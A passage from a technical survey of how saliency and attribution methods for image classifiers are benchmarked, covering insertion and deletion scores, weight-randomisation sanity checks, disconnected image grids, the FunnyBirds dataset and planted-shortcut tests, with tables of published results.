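Averaging over many starting images made both scores slightly worse, and averaging Grad-CAM++ over noisy copies did not help. Grad-CAM++ is already smooth, so the extra averaging had little speckle to remove. The flower scores are means over 500 images, with standard errors of about 0.007 for deletion, so the slightly worse deletion score could be due to chance.

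Guo and colleagues' results also show that the two benchmarks can disagree badly. Occlusion, which hides one square of the image at a time, scored far better than integrated gradients on insertion (0.507 versus 0.368) but far worse on deletion (0.285 versus 0.078). Guo and colleagues rank each method on ten removal-based measures and average the ranks, which puts integrated gradients at 5.4 and occlusion at 10.9 for this network. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) similarly proposes a benchmark, Meta-Rank, that evaluates methods across multiple settings. Combining results makes a ranking less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it can't remove a bias that all the tests share, such as one toward removing solid regions.

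*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares an optimised soft mask with several alternatives on the transformer DeiT-III-B. The table gives the soft mask's lead in points, with a confidence interval.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Rival | Lead of the optimised mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | grey | SmoothGrad | 29.1 (27.3 to 30.8) |
| Insertion | grey | extremal perturbations | 17.5 (15.7 to 19.3) |
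| ROAD, least relevant first | average of neighbours, plus noise | SmoothGrad | 14.0 (12.6 to 15.4) |
| ROAD, least relevant first | average of neighbours, plus noise | integrated gradients | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.6) |

The mask beats SmoothGrad easily but has no detectable lead over integrated gradients on ROAD, so these results don't show that optimising is better than averaging in general. They also suggest that the two ways of averaging gradients differ considerably.

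Among methods that average over masks or attention, the best one depends on the network. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that, among the existing methods it tested, RISE had the best insertion and deletion scores on the transformer ViT-B/16, while attention rollout had the best insertion score on DINOv2. RISE had done badly on Jia and colleagues' photographs of defective objects, so they checked whether its coarse masks were the cause. Refining the grid from 8 × 8 cells to 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 didn't help consistently. The deletion score went from 0.886 to 0.893 (16 × 16) and 0.839 (32 × 32) for the ResNet, and from 0.656 to 0.989 and 0.914 for ViT-Tiny. However, they used only 50 images for the finer grids instead of 200, and didn't test whether more masks would help. A finer grid has many more possible masks, so it probably needs a larger sample of them.

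The methods differ more clearly in running time than in some of these scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports 6.34 seconds per map for RISE and 33.50 for extremal perturbations on one graphics card. A newer optimised method in the same paper takes 1.58 seconds.

That paper also examines whether an optimiser can achieve a high insertion score with a mask that leads the network to the right class through different internal activations from those it uses for the intact photograph. Insertion records only the class score, so it can't distinguish such a mask from one that reveals the original evidence.

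## Benchmarks with a known answer

Removal benchmarks can rank maps even when no one knows which pixels the network used. In other tests, researchers know part of the correct result in advance. If they destroy a network's weights, its map should change, and if they cut a region off from the class score, the map should be blank there.

### Destroying the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compute a map for a trained network, replace the top layer's weights with random numbers, and compute the map again. They repeat this for each layer below until no learned weights remain. An edge detector would give the same picture at every step because it ignores the network. If a method's map also hardly changes, the method can't be explaining what the network learned.

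A second test trains a network on shuffled labels. The network can only memorise its training images, so its maps for new images should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed most clearly. Its maps barely changed after every weight was randomized. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, and SmoothGrad's maps also changed in the label test.

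The result for integrated gradients depends on how we compare the maps. For a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high when computed without the signs of the attributions, but it fell to zero almost immediately when computed with them. If a four-pixel map changes from (4, −3, 2, −1) to (4, 3, −2, −1), for example, the rank correlation is 1 without signs and 0.2 with them.

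The black baseline contributes to this, because every black pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black, and two unrelated networks give the other pixels independent random scores. The expected rank correlation between their maps is about 0.98 if signs are ignored and 0 if they are kept. The signed comparison better shows whether the explanation has changed, but someone who sees only absolute values would notice little difference.

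*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a rank correlation close to zero for integrated gradients once the last layer is randomized. Grad-CAM passes less clearly than it seems to, because its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backprop's did, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares maps patch by patch.

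### Why a faithful map may change only a little

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the similarity. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score.

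Comparing maps before and after randomising the weights puts averaging at a disadvantage. Suppose a gradient map contains a pattern with variance 1 that survives randomisation and noise with variance 9 that doesn't. The correlation between the maps before and after is 1/10. If averaging over 50 noisy copies reduces the noise variance to 9/50, the correlation rises to 1/1.18, or 0.85. The averaged map seems much less sensitive to the weights, although it contains the same pattern.

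Randomising from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark throughout. Strong activations tend to remain influential after randomisation. Suppose a neuron receives activations of 10 and 1, and we draw both weights from a bell curve centred on 0. When the first contribution is positive, the second exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

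Randomising a layer changes some networks less than might be expected. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's class scores remained correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have remained similar too.

Two tests of Guided Backprop give conflicting results. It fails the randomisation test, but it clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients in a test that blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches of each photograph and measured the drop in the class probability. The second result doesn't establish that Guided Backprop is faithful. Blurring changes a patch most where it contains edges, and Guided Backprop emphasises edges, so the test may favour it.

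Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the map at all. They also suggest comparing only the parts of the image to which the lower layers respond, and excluding signals that pass through skip connections, but they think these refinements are hard to define for networks in general. Randomising the lowest layers first would destroy the strong activations first, which might make the test more informative. Researchers still use the original procedure, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which compares maps by absolute correlation.

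Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images also affects the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network's map and a random network's map may both highlight it. They therefore combined pairs of small photographs, one from each of two groups of classes. For instance, the correct label for a picture of an espresso and a baboon was always "espresso".

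Yona and Greenfeld trained a ResNet18 on these pairs until it reached 77% accuracy. In their examples, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network. Guided Backprop therefore passes the revised test, as the plain gradient does. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that such tests may be too weak to tell methods apart.

### Grids in which only one picture counts

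The pointing game tests whether the highest point of a map falls on an object marked in advance, so a faithful map scores badly if the network relies on the background.

A grid of photographs removes part of this problem. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe a test that combines four photographs of different classes, each of which the network classifies with at least 99% confidence on its own. The score for a class is

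L = positive attribution in the correct cell / positive attribution in all four cells

A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. The background of the correct photograph now counts as correct too. But the network can still use the other cells. If two cells contain dogs, the fur in one may raise the score for the breed in the other, and a faithful map would lose points for showing this.

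Rao and colleagues pass each photograph in a grid through the convolutional layers separately and give each one its own classifier, so no classifier's output can depend on another cell. Any attribution to another cell is therefore certainly wrong, as it was for the strip of the image that the network built by Taimeskhanov and colleagues could not see. Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight the class wherever it appears.

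They computed 2,000 maps per method for each kind of grid, on VGG11 and ResNet18. The table summarises the results.

| Method | Where they applied it | Ordinary grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | pixels | close to chance | nearly perfect |
| Integrated gradients | pixels | close to chance | nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | last convolutional layer | good | worse, because it highlights both pictures of the class |
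| RISE | pixels | poor | poor |

The disconnected grid is the stronger test of faithfulness because it can prove that an attribution is wrong, though passing it doesn't prove that an attribution is right. The gradient at a disconnected pixel is always 0, so gradient methods pass almost automatically. A map with one random pixel highlighted in the correct cell would also score 1. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge the attributions inside the correct cell.

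They blame RISE's poor scores on its random masks, which assign importance to whatever is visible at the same time as the correct cell. The constant background of a RISE map may also contribute. Suppose the mean class score is 0.6 when a pixel in the correct cell is visible and 0.5 when a pixel elsewhere is visible. With these raw values, the correct cell gets 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.5), or 29%, barely more than the 25% expected by chance. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel would raise this to 100% without changing the ranking of the pixels.

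### The effect of layer choice and smoothing

Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of the network, while a gradient map at the pixels explains all of it. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input to the last convolutional layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid, and Grad-CAM did badly when applied at the pixels. Its lead in the table therefore comes mainly from the choice of layer and is only weak evidence for averaging gradients over a channel.

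Rao and colleagues also tried blurring the finished maps, which averages neighbouring pixels. On VGG11, with a blur 257 pixels wide on a grid of 448 × 448 pixels, integrated gradients computed at the input pixels outperformed Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also worked better than applying SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies, to integrated gradients.

Blurring can help. Suppose the correct cell has attributions of 5, −4, 5 and −4, and another cell has 4, −5, 4 and −5. If we count only positive values, the correct cell gets 10/18 of the total, or 56%. If we first average each neighbouring pair, the values become 0.5 in the correct cell and −0.5 in the other, so the correct cell gets 100%.

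Opposite signs should cancel here because, in networks like VGG11, gradient times input adds up to the class score apart from constant terms, so the sum over a region is that region's contribution. Blurring loses information about which pixels within the region matter, and a test with cells 224 pixels wide can't detect that loss. On the disconnected grid, blurring slightly lowered the scores because some attribution spread into neighbouring cells.

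Blurring gradient times input didn't help on ResNet18, or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the activations between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that the recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions and shifts information into the constant terms, which gradient times input leaves out. Blurring did improve integrated gradients on ResNet18, so smoothing may help one method but not another on the same network.

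### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built the *FunnyBirds* dataset to test whether a map ranks the evidence correctly within a picture, which a grid can't show. The dataset has 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. There are 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a program can redraw any bird without one of its parts.

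Redrawing the bird without a part avoids the black or blurred patches of ordinary deletion tests. Hesse and colleagues randomly removed parts from the birds in half of the training images, so a missing beak is not out of distribution for the network. For each test image, they removed one part at a time and ranked the parts by how far the class score fell. They then added up the map's attribution on each part and compared the resulting ranking with the first.

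The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. (The published scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no relationship, so these figures are conversions.)

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
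| Attention rollout | not applicable | not applicable | 0.52 |

Averaging gradients along a path improved the order on all three networks, but the best correlation is only 0.58, and the differences between RISE, Grad-CAM and gradient times input on ResNet-50 are too small to mean much. Retraining the network changed the correlation by up to 0.06 for the two gradient methods that Hesse and colleagues checked.

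Grad-CAM may score low on ResNet-50 because its grid is coarse, as with Jia and colleagues' wafers. Hesse and colleagues also note that coarse maps may do poorly on small parts.

Another of their tests measures whether the map changes appropriately with the class. They choose two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture, and check whether the map for each species favours the parts that species shares. Integrated gradients succeeded in 91–98% of comparisons, depending on the network. Taking absolute values reduced this to 74–86%, presumably because negative attributions help to identify parts that count against a class. Grad-CAM succeeded in only 48% on the transformer, about the same as guessing. The test doesn't apply to attention rollout, which produces the same map for every class.

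The "known" order of importance also assumes that the parts are independent, because it comes from removing one part at a time. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which needn't be true of the network. If the beak and the tail each identify the species on their own, for example, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so the test would count both as unimportant.

### Planted evidence that is easy to see

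Researchers can also plant a shortcut, like Borji and Lin's x-shaped patch, but a conspicuous patch makes the test too easy for some methods. An edge detector would highlight an x on a plain background whether or not the network had learned to use it.

*Feature salience* (2026) raises the concern that an artificial lesion that stands out visually in a medical image may give an attribution method a higher score than it would earn on less visible evidence. The paper recommends re-examining earlier successes of attribution methods in case the informative features were also the most conspicuous.

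One of Yona and Greenfeld's experiments includes a good control for methods that simply highlight the most conspicuous object. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Such a method would give the same map for both networks, so it would be wrong about at least one. In the examples Yona and Greenfeld show, plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each network. However, they judged these examples by eye, so the experiment doesn't measure how often either method succeeds.

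### Whether the benchmarks agree on a ranking

Benchmarks often rank the same methods differently. Guided Backprop does worst on weight randomisation but beats several gradient methods in Binder and colleagues' patch-blurring test. Integrated gradients, computed at the pixels, scores close to chance on an ordinary grid and nearly perfectly on a disconnected one. On FunnyBirds, gradient times input has the lowest correlation on every network, while integrated gradients, RISE and Grad-CAM each have the highest on one network.

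Even on a single network, the best method depends on the test. On the transformer, RISE ordered the parts best, but integrated gradients had the higher overall score (0.82 against 0.77) once Hesse and colleagues included their other tests. Taking absolute values lowered the overall score of integrated gradients on all three networks, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found that ranking pixels by absolute value improved the method's ROAR score.

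The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. The disconnected grid checks only whether a method assigns attribution to regions that cannot affect the output, while the bird test checks how it ranks the parts. A method could do well on one and badly on the other even if both tests are sound. An average over the tests may therefore hide the failure that matters most to a particular user.

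Integrated gradients does better than gradient times input on the birds for all three networks, and it had better deletion scores on all four networks in the earlier comparison. The two tests remove evidence in different ways, so their agreement supports averaging along a path more strongly than either result alone.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, with 13 attribution methods, eight networks and five measures applied to the same 1,000 photographs. Using the same images and processing should make it easier to separate the effect of the network from that of the method. But its localisation scores rely on marked objects, so they have the same weakness as the pointing game.

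### From planted evidence to ordinary networks

If a method passes a test in which researchers planted the cause, it can find that kind of cause, which is usually a single compact object on which the network depends almost entirely. An ordinary classifier may recognise a husky from its fur, ears and surroundings, some of which duplicate or modify each other's effect. A mask that shows the smallest sufficient region would pass a test with one planted patch but could miss duplicate evidence in an ordinary image.

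Scores also depend on the network's design. BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches and produces its own attribution maps, had the highest overall score on FunnyBirds, 0.90. Hesse and colleagues suggest it does well because its structure is close to that of an attribution map. A method that works on such a network may not work on one whose patches interact. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a theoretical result that a large positive attribution from the classical local methods doesn't establish that the feature matters if we assume very little about the model.

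We can more readily generalize a failure from a benchmark to other networks when we know its cause. For example, Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which can mislead in any network whose later layers treat positions differently.

Someone who needs to explain a particular network could train one copy of it on images where a small marker determines the label, and a second copy on the same images with labels that don't depend on the marker. A suitable attribution method should highlight the marker only for the first copy. Varying the marker's size, contrast and position would show when the method stops finding it. Adding a second marker that is also enough on its own to determine the label would test how the method handles duplicate evidence. The copies would still differ from the original network, so success would support the method but wouldn't confirm that any particular map of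 the original is faithful.
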